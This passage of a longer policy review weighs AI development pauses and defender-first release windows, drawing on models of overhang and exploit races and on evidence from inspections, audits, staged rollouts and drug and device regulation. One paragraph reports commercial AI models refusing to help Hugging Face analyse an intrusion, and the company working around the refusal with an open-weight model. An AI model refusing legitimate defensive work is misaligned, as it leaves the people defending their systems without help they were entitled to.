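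One premise is that a pause would stop the training of large models but not research on chips, which have many other uses. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every 2.5 years, making it 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times after twenty. That is a serious increase for a long pause, but during a six-month pause like the one the open letter requested, it would grow by only about 15%. Gan's figure, a doubling every six months, is much faster because it measures the chips that laboratories have installed, and that number also depends on how much they spend. Gan does not consider that a company barred from training new models might well buy fewer chips.

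The argument also depends on the pause ending abruptly, so that developers can use all the new hardware at once. A gradual end would spread out the jump, but Belrose doubts that governments would manage one, and points out that even then the computing power developers could legally use would grow faster than it would have without a pause. The premise of an abrupt end fits a pause that collapses, but not one that ends with a working regulator in place, as David Manheim proposed, because the regulator could refuse to allow the large jump.

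The argument also requires a sudden jump to be more dangerous than the same progress in small steps. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such jumps, because researchers have less time to notice bad behaviour and cannot rely on well-tested AI from the previous generation to help correct it. People who disagree about most other questions in AI safety tend to agree that sudden jumps are more dangerous.

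Finally, the extra danger must outweigh whatever researchers learn during the pause. Belrose expects them to learn little if they can only study models like GPT-4. She cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and produced theories that she thinks have aged badly. Her argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from today's models.

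Belrose expects other countries to continue while some pause. This supports her claim that a pause would put less careful developers in the lead, but it weakens the overhang argument, because those developers would use the new chips as they arrived. The worldwide jump at the end of the pause would then be smaller. The largest overhang would follow a pause that nearly everyone observed, the kind she considers least likely.

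Past technologies provide little guidance. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds that past cases are uncommon, with land speed records as a partial exception. A commenter suggested the naval treaties between the world wars, after which the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly. Another replied that the country built them because it was at war, and the data on navies' total tonnage were too poor to settle the question. A reader of the blog of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, questioned the comparison itself, because progress in most technologies depends on research in the field, while progress in AI may depend on computing power, which gets cheaper during a pause.

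Overhang can involve investment and software as well as chips. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, capability depends on all three, and explosive progress starts at a fixed level of capability. If developers reach that level with more of one, they need less of the others, which leaves more room for those to improve rapidly afterwards. The parameters are arbitrary, so the model illustrates how the trade-off works but can't be used to estimate its size.

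Even if there is a jump, it isn't necessarily harmful. In Gan's one-laboratory scenario, catching up after a year-long pause with no learning saves 0.173 of hazard, net of the wait. Moving to more capable models accounts for 0.693 of hazard, half the scenario's total of 1.386. If haste made those moves about a quarter more dangerous, the saving would disappear, and any further increase would make the pause harmful. If researchers learned at the usual rate during the year, the moves would have to become more than four times as dangerous before the pause backfired. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a pause in which nobody makes much progress on safety.

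### Attackers with other routes

A developer who withholds a model also needs to know who has alternatives to it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) divides the people affected into sophisticated attackers, casual attackers and defenders. A state agency might steal the model, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign model. Volunteers who maintain free software often have none of these options.

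In the model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. If the chance of finding one is constant at a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey values early access more than late access, using a discount rate ρ, and shows that each group's expected access under restriction is worth

λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

The discounted value of access during the restricted period rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so sophisticated attackers gain more from that period than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for these attackers (an average wait of 12.6 months) and 0.70 for defenders (about 17 months). With a discount rate ρ of 0.35, the attackers' access is worth 2.09 discounted years and the defenders' 1.90.

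The result is almost a truism, since whoever finds a substitute sooner has it for longer. It does not mean that the developer should release the model. After a year of restriction at the baseline rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, as would nearly all casual attackers, most of whom have no other route to one. Immediate release would therefore help defenders more than sophisticated attackers, if both groups find the model equally useful, but it would help casual attackers most. If there are many casual attackers and they do serious damage, restriction can be worthwhile even though it does not stop sophisticated ones.

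Safeguards can also keep defenders from using models they have access to. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to analyse an intrusion into its own systems. Commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands because their filters treated the material as offensive cyber activity. The company finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own computers. Commey cites this as a case of restriction hindering defence, though one incident doesn't show how often this happens.

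Commey compares policies by adding up their benefits, misuse and lasting harm over time. At the baseline values, giving selected defenders the model first comes out slightly ahead of releasing the weights with safeguards at once, and both do better than keeping the model under permanent control. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards is best in 44%, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the ranges Commey chooses for the assumptions. Permanent control is best in 32% of cases when the ranges are wider and 8% when they are narrower. It is also best in under 3% of the cases where casual misuse is lowest and 38% of those where it is highest.

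### How often a head start works

In a defender-first window, selected defenders have the model for a time τ before the public gets it. To gain anything from the exclusive period, they have to put protection in place before the window closes and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose they finish at a rate of μ per year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ. The probability density of finishing at time *t* is μ*e*^(−μ*t*), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is *e*^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up from 0 to τ gives

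μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

which agrees with Commey's Proposition 5. The first factor is the chance that defenders would win the race if the window never closed. The second is the fraction of those wins that come in time.

If λ = 0.95 and μ = 2, defenders take six months on average and the first factor is 2/2.95, or 68%. A three-month window then succeeds 35% of the time, and a one-year window succeeds 64% of the time.

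| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to find a substitute | 3-month window | 1-year window | No closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.6 months | 35% | 64% | 68% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's baseline) | 12.6 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 32% | 49% | 50% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |

Lengthening the window helps less and less, and it cannot make up for slow defenders. If the defenders in the first row took three months on average to deploy instead of six, a three-month window would succeed 57% of the time, nearly as often as a one-year window does when they take six. Money for testing and installing patches may therefore help as much as several more months of exclusive access.

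The formula describes a single typical deployment. A 64% chance does not mean that 64% of vulnerable systems end up protected, because many of their owners may not be among the selected defenders. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model.

### A release game for Claude Mythos Preview

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, try to calculate how long such a window should be for particular models. In their game, the developer chooses how many weeks defenders have the new model while attackers have only the previous one. The two sides then race over the same software flaws. Attackers have to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Defenders have to find the flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which users take time to install. Attackers can also study a shipped patch to discover the flaw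 it repairs.

For the installation time, the researchers used industry data on how long software companies take to fix known flaws, which is 63 days on average. They had no direct data on how fast the AI models work, so they gave GPT-5.1 benchmark results and the developers' documentation, and asked it to play five kinds of security expert. Each "expert" estimated the chance that a model would complete each step in a week. For finding a flaw, the average estimate was 22% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 31% for its successor in the game, Claude Mythos Preview. For writing an exploit, the averages were 14% and 26%.

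A step with probability *p* per week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. The estimates therefore imply the following times for a single flaw, excluding the route through a shipped patch.

| Who has which model | Attackers' average time to a working exploit | Defenders' average time to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
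| Only defenders have Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the better model to everyone speeds up both sides but widens the attackers' lead, because attackers have fewer steps to complete and the new model improves most at writing exploits. Giving it only to defenders puts them slightly ahead. For two flaws at once, the best period of defender-only access to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release, from 0.34 to 0.27. For a single flaw, the best period is 12 weeks.

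Landolt and colleagues also varied the estimates within the range of the panel's disagreement, and some period of early access was still best for Mythos Preview in 95% of 150 trials. But all five "experts" on the panel were the same model and probably shared its mistakes, which makes this result less reassuring. The best length for the window also depends on how much the developer loses from each week of delay. The researchers had no data on that, so they chose a value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. They say the game can be used to identify a good strategy but not a precise duration.

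The game's most important assumption is that attackers stay one generation behind for as long as the developer wishes. It includes no rival laboratories, stolen models or open-weight substitutes, so it can be used to work out how long a head start should last only when the developer can guarantee that head start.

### Measured leads in 2026

According to Commey, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's internal evaluations from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The size of the change is uncertain because the institute gave no breakdown by model for the earlier figure, and the newer evidence on long attacks comes from only a handful of simulated networks.

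These measurements are broadly consistent with the six-month lag in Gan's scenario. Under his formula, followers who are four to seven months behind would take eight to 14 months to catch up after the leader halts if they get 80% of their progress from the leader, and four to seven months if they learn nothing from it. A company considering a pause would therefore want to know how much its rivals depend on copying it, which can't be inferred from the lag.

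The measured lag is a bigger problem for the 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues recommend. The window lasts five and a half months, in the middle of the institute's range, so attackers might well be able to download an equally capable model before it closes. Defenders who take six months on average have a 49% chance of finishing before a substitute arrives if it arrives after exactly four months, and a 69% chance if it arrives after exactly seven. Keeping the original model private after the substitute arrives does not extend their head start.

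Attackers may follow a different timetable. A well-funded group could steal the withheld model much earlier. A casual attacker might have to wait longer, because some open-weight models need a great deal of hardware. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Cost is less of a barrier when another company hosts the model. The institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attack on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, though these figures don't account for how often the attack succeeds. Commey notes that nobody has yet measured how long sophisticated attackers take to obtain an adequate substitute, or how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection.

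## Randomised experiments on inspections, audits and staged rollouts

The models of pauses and head starts use numbers that their makers mostly had to assume. Outside AI, researchers have measured the effects of some related safeguards by assigning them at random.

### Safety inspections in California

California's workplace safety regulator picks some workplaces for inspection by lottery. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. They looked at how injuries changed over time in each group, so a workplace that had always been dangerous would not distort the result.

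Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. If both figures are right, the average injury also cost about 19% less, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. But a few very expensive injuries can make up much of the total cost in a group of 409 workplaces, so the 26% figure is probably the less reliable of the two.

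The inspected workplaces did not have to wait for permission to operate, so any safety gains from inspections came from employers removing hazards or fearing penalties, not from a pause in work.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons. The plants chose the auditors themselves and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

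*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. A lottery assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

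The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

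The new arrangement reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors taking part.

The researchers measured pollution at the plants again about six months after the last audits. The table gives the main effects of the reform. Each true effect probably lies within two standard errors of its estimate.

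| Outcome | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as legal | −23.4 percentage points | 3.9 |
| Average pollution, all pollutants | −0.21 standard deviations | 0.10 |
| Average water pollution | −0.30 standard deviations | 0.16 |
| Average air pollution | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.06 |
| Readings actually within the legal limit | +2.7 percentage points | 2.7 |

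The effect on reporting is very clear, but the effect on pollution is less clear. A few plants outside the reform had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated drop in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

Average pollution fell but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. They were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when readings were up to one and a half times the limit. Better information seems to have changed behaviour only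 where the regulator was likely to act on it.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the reform became eligible for it at the same time. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the checking might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

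### More inspections from the same regulator

In a second experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the paper by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policies. Inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit the chosen plants and to cite them for violations, but the plants complied with pollution standards only slightly more often.

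The researchers argue that the extra visits went to the wrong places. When the regulator chooses which plants to visit, it inspects half of them less than once a year and may visit those it expects to pollute most ten times a year. The experiment required it to assign the extra visits at random. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, an inspection the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. That ratio comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the experimental results. The same model implies that the regulator still knows too little about which plants pollute, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

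Random inspections did reduce injuries in California. This is compatible with the Gujarat result because the California study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, while many plants in Gujarat were already receiving visits. The second Gujarat experiment also shows that a regulator can double its inspections and citations without changing much else. The number of reviews an agency completes is therefore a poor measure of whether the reviews work.

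### Debriefs

Some reviews take place after an event to help the people involved do better next time. The US Army calls these after-action reviews, and hospitals and airlines usually call them debriefs. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples, with a total of 2,136 individuals or teams. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average.

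Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement, but their percentages match changes in percentile rank. An effect of 0.67 would move an average performer from the middle of the comparison group to about the 75th percentile. That could mean many fewer mistakes or only slightly fewer, depending on how much performance varies between people.

Only six of the 46 samples came from real work. The other 40 used simulated tasks, such as training exercises. The average effect was 0.56 in real settings and 0.70 in simulations, but the gap disappears without three studies that had unusually large effects. Outcomes included simulator reports, game scores, hospital records and expert ratings. Studies that used ratings found an average effect of 1.07, compared with 0.58 for objective measures, so part of the apparent benefit may reflect the raters' judgement rather than better performance.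 Many of the studies also did not assign debriefs at random. A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found a larger average effect of 0.79, according to Muñoz (2022), a study of after-action reviews and the loss of skills after training.

These debriefs took 18 minutes on average. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded reviews whose main purpose was evaluation, on the grounds that people become defensive and share less when they expect punishment, so the evidence doesn't cover an official investigation that could end in a fine. In the Gujarat audits, by contrast, fear of penalties is the most likely reason that the worst polluters cleaned up. The difference may be that an engineer can measure what comes out of a chimney without the owner's cooperation, while a surgical team that wants to know why it made a mistake depends on what its members are willing to say.

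### Releasing software to random users

Software companies run far more experiments than regulators do. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that Microsoft calls controlled rollout. The company releases an update to successively larger groups of users, called rings. Within each ring, it gives the update to a random group of users, leaves a similar group on the old version, and compares the two groups' crashes, loading times and product use.

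| Ring | Number of users | Usual length | Change the test looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | under 100 to several hundred | up to a week | about 10% |
| Employees who use the product regularly | hundreds to thousands | up to a week | about 10% |
| Outside volunteers | tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | 1–3% |
| General public | hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | about 0.5% |

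The company decides in advance what an update has to achieve to leave each ring. If the update passes, everyone in that ring gets it and a new experiment starts in the next ring. If an important measure gets significantly worse, the system alerts the engineers, who can also set the system to stop the rollout automatically when the harm is extreme.

A gradual release is much less sensitive without a random comparison group. The company has to compare crashes before and after the update, and crash numbers also change with weekends, holidays and other updates. Xia and colleagues say this kind of monitoring can usually detect only changes of about 10% or more. It also relies heavily on comments from early users, who are more enthusiastic than most.

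In 2017 Microsoft tested a new default view in Word for Android phones, which enlarged the text to make editing easier. Most of the outside volunteers who sent comments liked it, but they turned out not to be typical. In the experiment, engagement rose among the roughly 30% of users who created or edited documents and fell among the larger number who only read them. Rapid switching out of the default view rose by 13%. Because of these results, the Word team redesigned the feature and released a more modest version, which it probably would not have done based on the comments alone.

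The number of users needed depends on how small a change the company wants to detect. Xia and colleagues give the approximation

*n* = 16σ² / (Δμ)²,

where *n* is the number of users in each group, μ the average of the measure on the old version, σ its standard deviation and Δ the proportional change. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the number of users. The rarity of the harm matters just as much. To detect a 10% rise in a fault that affects one user in 100, the formula requires about 158,000 users in each group. If the fault affects one in 10,000, it requires 16 million.

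Controlled rollouts provide good evidence about individual updates but not about the effect of staging. Microsoft randomises which users receive an update first. To measure how much harm staging prevents, it would have to randomly assign each update to be released either in stages or to everyone at once. Xia and colleagues examined several hundred rollouts of Microsoft Office, but used only descriptive statistics.

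On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to 8.5 million Windows computers at once. Airports shut down, banks froze and hospitals went offline. VWO's *A Product Team Guide to Safe Feature Releases Using Progressive Rollouts* puts the worldwide cost above $10 billion and blames the decision to skip a gradual release. VWO sells tools for gradual releases, but its diagnosis is plausible because the computers failed almost immediately. A first stage with 1% of them would have disabled about 85,000 machines and given CrowdStrike an obvious reason to stop. CrowdStrike later said it would send such updates to a small group first and then widen the release in stages.

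Staging would have worked well against this fault because the fault appeared immediately and was impossible to miss. But security updates protect against current attacks, so every hour of the first stage leaves the other 99% of computers without the new protection.

### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments varied the length of a delay. The workplaces and plants kept operating during their reviews, and Microsoft's users kept the old version of Word. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI company should wait three months or six. They provide better evidence that a review is worth having when the examiner doesn't depend on the company for work and somebody has the power to act on the findings.

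The Gujarat reform would be fairly easy to copy in laws that require audits of AI companies. A regulator could assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on the industry and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The second team could check whether the auditor reported the results honestly, but would have more trouble checking whether the tests measure the danger. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard way of measuring it, while experts still disagree about which test results would show that a model is too dangerous to release.

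Controlled rollout is useful for finding faults in AI products that are common and show up quickly, such as wrong answers or refusals of harmless requests. Like any trial release, it is much less useful against rare disasters. The comparison between groups also depends on an update affecting only the people who receive it. If someone in the trial group uses a new model to attack a hospital, the victims may well be in the comparison group or may not use the product at all.

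Perhaps no one has run a trial that assigns pauses or pre-release reviews to frontier models by lottery, and it would be hard to do. By Microsoft's sample-size formula, reliably detecting an effect as large as the fall in pollution in Gujarat, with one measurement per model, would take about 360 models in each group. Developers release far fewer frontier models than that in a year, and few would let a lottery decide their launch dates. Smaller questions are easier to study this way. A regulator could randomise which auditor examines which company, or which test results a second team checks. A developer with more applicants for early access than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare how quickly those who got access and those who didn't repair their software.

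## Statistical studies of drug review, device approval and waiting periods

Unlike the plants in Gujarat, makers of drugs and medical devices have to wait for permission, often for a year or more. Governments have changed the rules often enough for researchers to compare products with longer and shorter waits. These comparisons provide weaker evidence than random assignment would, but they involve actual delays.

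### Thalidomide in the United States

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It went on sale in 46 countries, and many doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, its sellers advertised it as completely safe until November 1961.

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell the drug in the United States. At that time a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, thought the safety data were inadequate and asked for more. Each incomplete answer let her restart the 60 days.

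At the end of the year a British doctor, Leslie Florence, wrote to the British Medical Journal about the drug. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that some patients who took it for eight months or longer had tingling feet and hands, cold extremities and cramps. Kelsey asked the company about this nerve damage, and then about the drug's safety in pregnancy. She still had no satisfactory answer in November 1961, when the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to phocomelia, a malformation in which a baby's hands grow close to the shoulders. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

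If Kelsey had let the first 60 days run out, Americans could have bought thalidomide for about a year before Lenz's discovery. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the toll at some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. The FDA later identified 17 affected children in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken samples that the company gave to doctors as part of a supposed trial, and the review did not stop the company from handing them out.

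*Safety in treatment* attributes the refusal to a lack of safety data, while *Thalidomide-Revisited* attributes it to the reports of nerve damage. Both can be true. Either way, Kelsey held the drug back mainly over one danger, and the delay spared Americans a different and much worse one. A delay can therefore help by allowing time for information to emerge that nobody was looking for at the start.

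That information came from patients in countries that had not waited. The drug's makers had confirmed its safety only in rodents. If every country had delayed thalidomide by the same 14 months without better tests, they would probably all have approved it without discovering the danger.

### The drugs that never arrived

Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended automatic approval. The best-known attempt to measure the law's drawbacks is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the law. His prediction stayed near the old level,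 so he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. He found little sign that the missing drugs would have been the ineffective ones, and he estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their spending on medicines.

The prediction holds only if nothing else relevant changed around 1962. But the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law passed, perhaps because chemists had already found the easier ones. Thalidomide also made companies and doctors more careful, regardless of the law. And counting new drugs gives a cure for a fatal disease the same weight as an antihistamine similar to existing ones.

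A comparison with Britain answers some of these objections. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas estimated in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as the British one, the 1962 law halved the number of new drugs per dollar, and other causes explain the rest of the decline. Britain also began to review drugs after thalidomide, though less strictly, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation in general. The 1962 law seems to have kept many drugs from American patients, though fewer than Peltzman estimated.

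### What faster review was worth

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

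Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 what patients gained and lost from faster review. Using drug sales and assumptions about how much more the drugs were worth to patients than they cost, they estimated that earlier access was worth $14–31 billion to patients and producers combined. At $100,000 per life-year, that is 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the losses, they took the drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons, and attributed all the deaths those drugs might have caused to faster review. That gave an upper limit of about 56,000 life-years lost.

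Even the lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss, which strongly supports faster review. But the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. The gain includes company profits and depends on the rate used to convert between money and life, while the loss leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on the market. The loss estimate is also much too high in one respect, because a slower reviewer would have approved many of the withdrawn drugs too.

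Average review time fell both because the FDA had more staff and because it had deadlines. With more reviewers, an agency can finish sooner and be just as thorough. Evidence that the reform as a whole was worthwhile therefore doesn't show whether a deadline does harm when reviewers are not ready.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in a 2008 New England Journal of Medicine paper that, after the reform, FDA approvals bunched in the last weeks before the deadlines. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

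The FDA checked the data and pointed out mistakes. Carpenter acknowledged them, replied that the agency's own records also contained errors, and published corrected figures that he said still supported the conclusion. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the FDA approved 88 drugs near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005, and 15% of them later had severe safety problems.

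Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs. With so few, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 24%. Correcting a single date can move a drug in or out of the group and shift the rate by about a percentage point, which is why the dispute over record-keeping mattered so much. The original figure of "more than five times" for withdrawals was already unreliable, because the odds could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28 times as high.

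A deadline is useful to researchers because its date doesn't depend on how dangerous the drug is. Suppose reviewers need 11 months to settle their doubts about each of two similar drugs. If one has a 10-month deadline and the other a 12-month deadline, only the first faces a rushed decision. A similar difference arose in the late 1990s, when the FDA's target for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10. An approval in the tenth month, which would once have been well ahead of the target, was now at the last minute.

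Most comparisons are harder to interpret, because reviewers influence when they finish. Suppose 80 of 100 drugs are straightforward and have a 5% chance of later problems, while the other 20 raise difficult questions and have a 20% chance. If reviewers approve the straightforward drugs early and debate the rest until the last week before the deadline, the drugs approved near the deadline will have four times the rate of problems, even though nobody hurried. Drugs approved after the deadline are also a poor comparison, because their makers may have supplied new data. The FDA may also watch a drug more closely after a difficult review, and so put a warning on it sooner.

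In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues examined more kinds of safety problem and again found more of them after approvals made just before the deadline. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested to them that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. That is consistent with rushed decisions, but it doesn't rule out sorting, in which harder cases end up near the deadline because they need longer discussion.

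### Does speed itself do harm?

Two other studies published in 2008 looked at the length of the review instead of its distance from a deadline, and their findings conflict. Mary Olson found that drugs approved after shorter reviews had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths and hospital admissions. Grabowski and Wang found no significant link between faster review and serious side effects once they allowed for how widely doctors prescribed each drug.

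Both studies rely on reports that doctors and companies send to the FDA, and the number of reports depends on how many people take a drug as well as on its risks. The FDA also gives its fastest reviews to drugs for serious diseases, whose patients are more likely to die whichever drug they take. Adjusting too little for how many people take a drug or how ill they are will make fast review look dangerous, while adjusting too much may hide a real effect. Review speed did not vary close to randomly in either study, so it is hard to settle the disagreement with their evidence.

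In 2017, Downing and colleagues published a study with better follow-up than earlier work. They followed 222 drugs, approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. Of these, 71 had at least one withdrawal, new black box warning or safety announcement.

| Kind of approval | Rate of later safety events, compared with other approvals |
|---|---|
| Shortly before the deadline | 1.9 times |
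| On early, indirect signs of benefit ("accelerated approval") | 2.2 times |
| After a review of under 200 days | 0.46 times |

The drugs with the shortest reviews had less than half as much trouble as the others, most likely because reviewers finish quickly when the evidence is clear. A short review therefore does not seem dangerous in itself. The near-deadline result supports Carpenter, but again it could come from hurry or from hard cases being decided close to the deadline.

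Half of the first safety events in this study came more than 4.2 years after approval, and many of the problems probably appeared only after large numbers of people had used the drug for a long time. Reviewers would not have found those problems by spending two more months on the same trial results. Accelerated approval had the highest rate of safety events of the three, and companies using it have less evidence when they apply, which a longer FDA review would not change.

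### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Europe has traditionally let private certifying bodies approve medical devices, often with less clinical evidence than the FDA demands, and makers have often sold new devices there first. In a 2016 study in the British Medical Journal, Hwang and colleagues compared 309 heart, bone and nerve devices. Regulators issued safety alerts or recalls for 27% of the devices approved first in Europe and 14% of those approved first in the United States. Adjusted for differences between the devices, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first group, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2.

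Companies choose where to apply first, and one with doubtful evidence has good reason to choose Europe. The gap in recalls may therefore come partly from which devices are submitted where, and only partly from the review. A strict review that drives weak devices elsewhere still protects the country that has it, so the cause of the gap hardly matters to patients there, but it matters a great deal in judging whether Europe would have had fewer recalls under American rules.

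Grennan and Town (2020) compared what doctors learned under the American and European systems about coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. They found patterns consistent with valuable learning from American testing, then used an economic model to weigh that learning against the harm of later access. In the model, American requirements were about right, and Europe would have gained from more testing. This is rare evidence that the benefits of a regulator's delay roughly made up for the harm it caused, but it concerns a high-risk product and depends on the model.

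### Devices that moved to lighter rules

The FDA puts devices in three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, usually need clinical evidence, and approval costs a company $75 million on average. Class II devices generally only have to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Showing this costs about $24 million and delays a product by ten months. Makers of most Class I devices only have to register their factories. The cost estimates come from a survey of 204 mostly young firms, so they may not be typical.

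Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved a whole type of device to a lower regulatory class. He compared changes over time in those devices with changes in similar devices that kept their class. Companies say these moves are hard to predict. The change for contact lenses, for example, took nearly a decade.

| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
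|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | more than doubled | up 62%, though not clearly in the preferred comparison |
| Firms new to the market | up 600%, from one every ten years per device type | up 72% |
| Price of procedures that use the device | little change | down 32% |
| Hospital admissions reported | no clear change, possibly up | down 61–71% |

The first column is based on only 12 types of device, so a real increase in harm could easily have gone undetected. The second is more surprising, because reports of serious harm dropped after companies no longer had to show anybody that their product was safe.

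Rogers thinks the threat of lawsuits took the place of regulation. In the 1990s, a company that had met the Class II requirements could often use that as a defence when an injured patient sued. Once its device moved to Class I, the company lost this defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. If he is right, large companies should have improved most, because a small one can go bankrupt instead of paying damages, and Rogers found that they did. He found no improvement after a round of deregulation in 2015, when the makers of the devices involved had already lost the defence.

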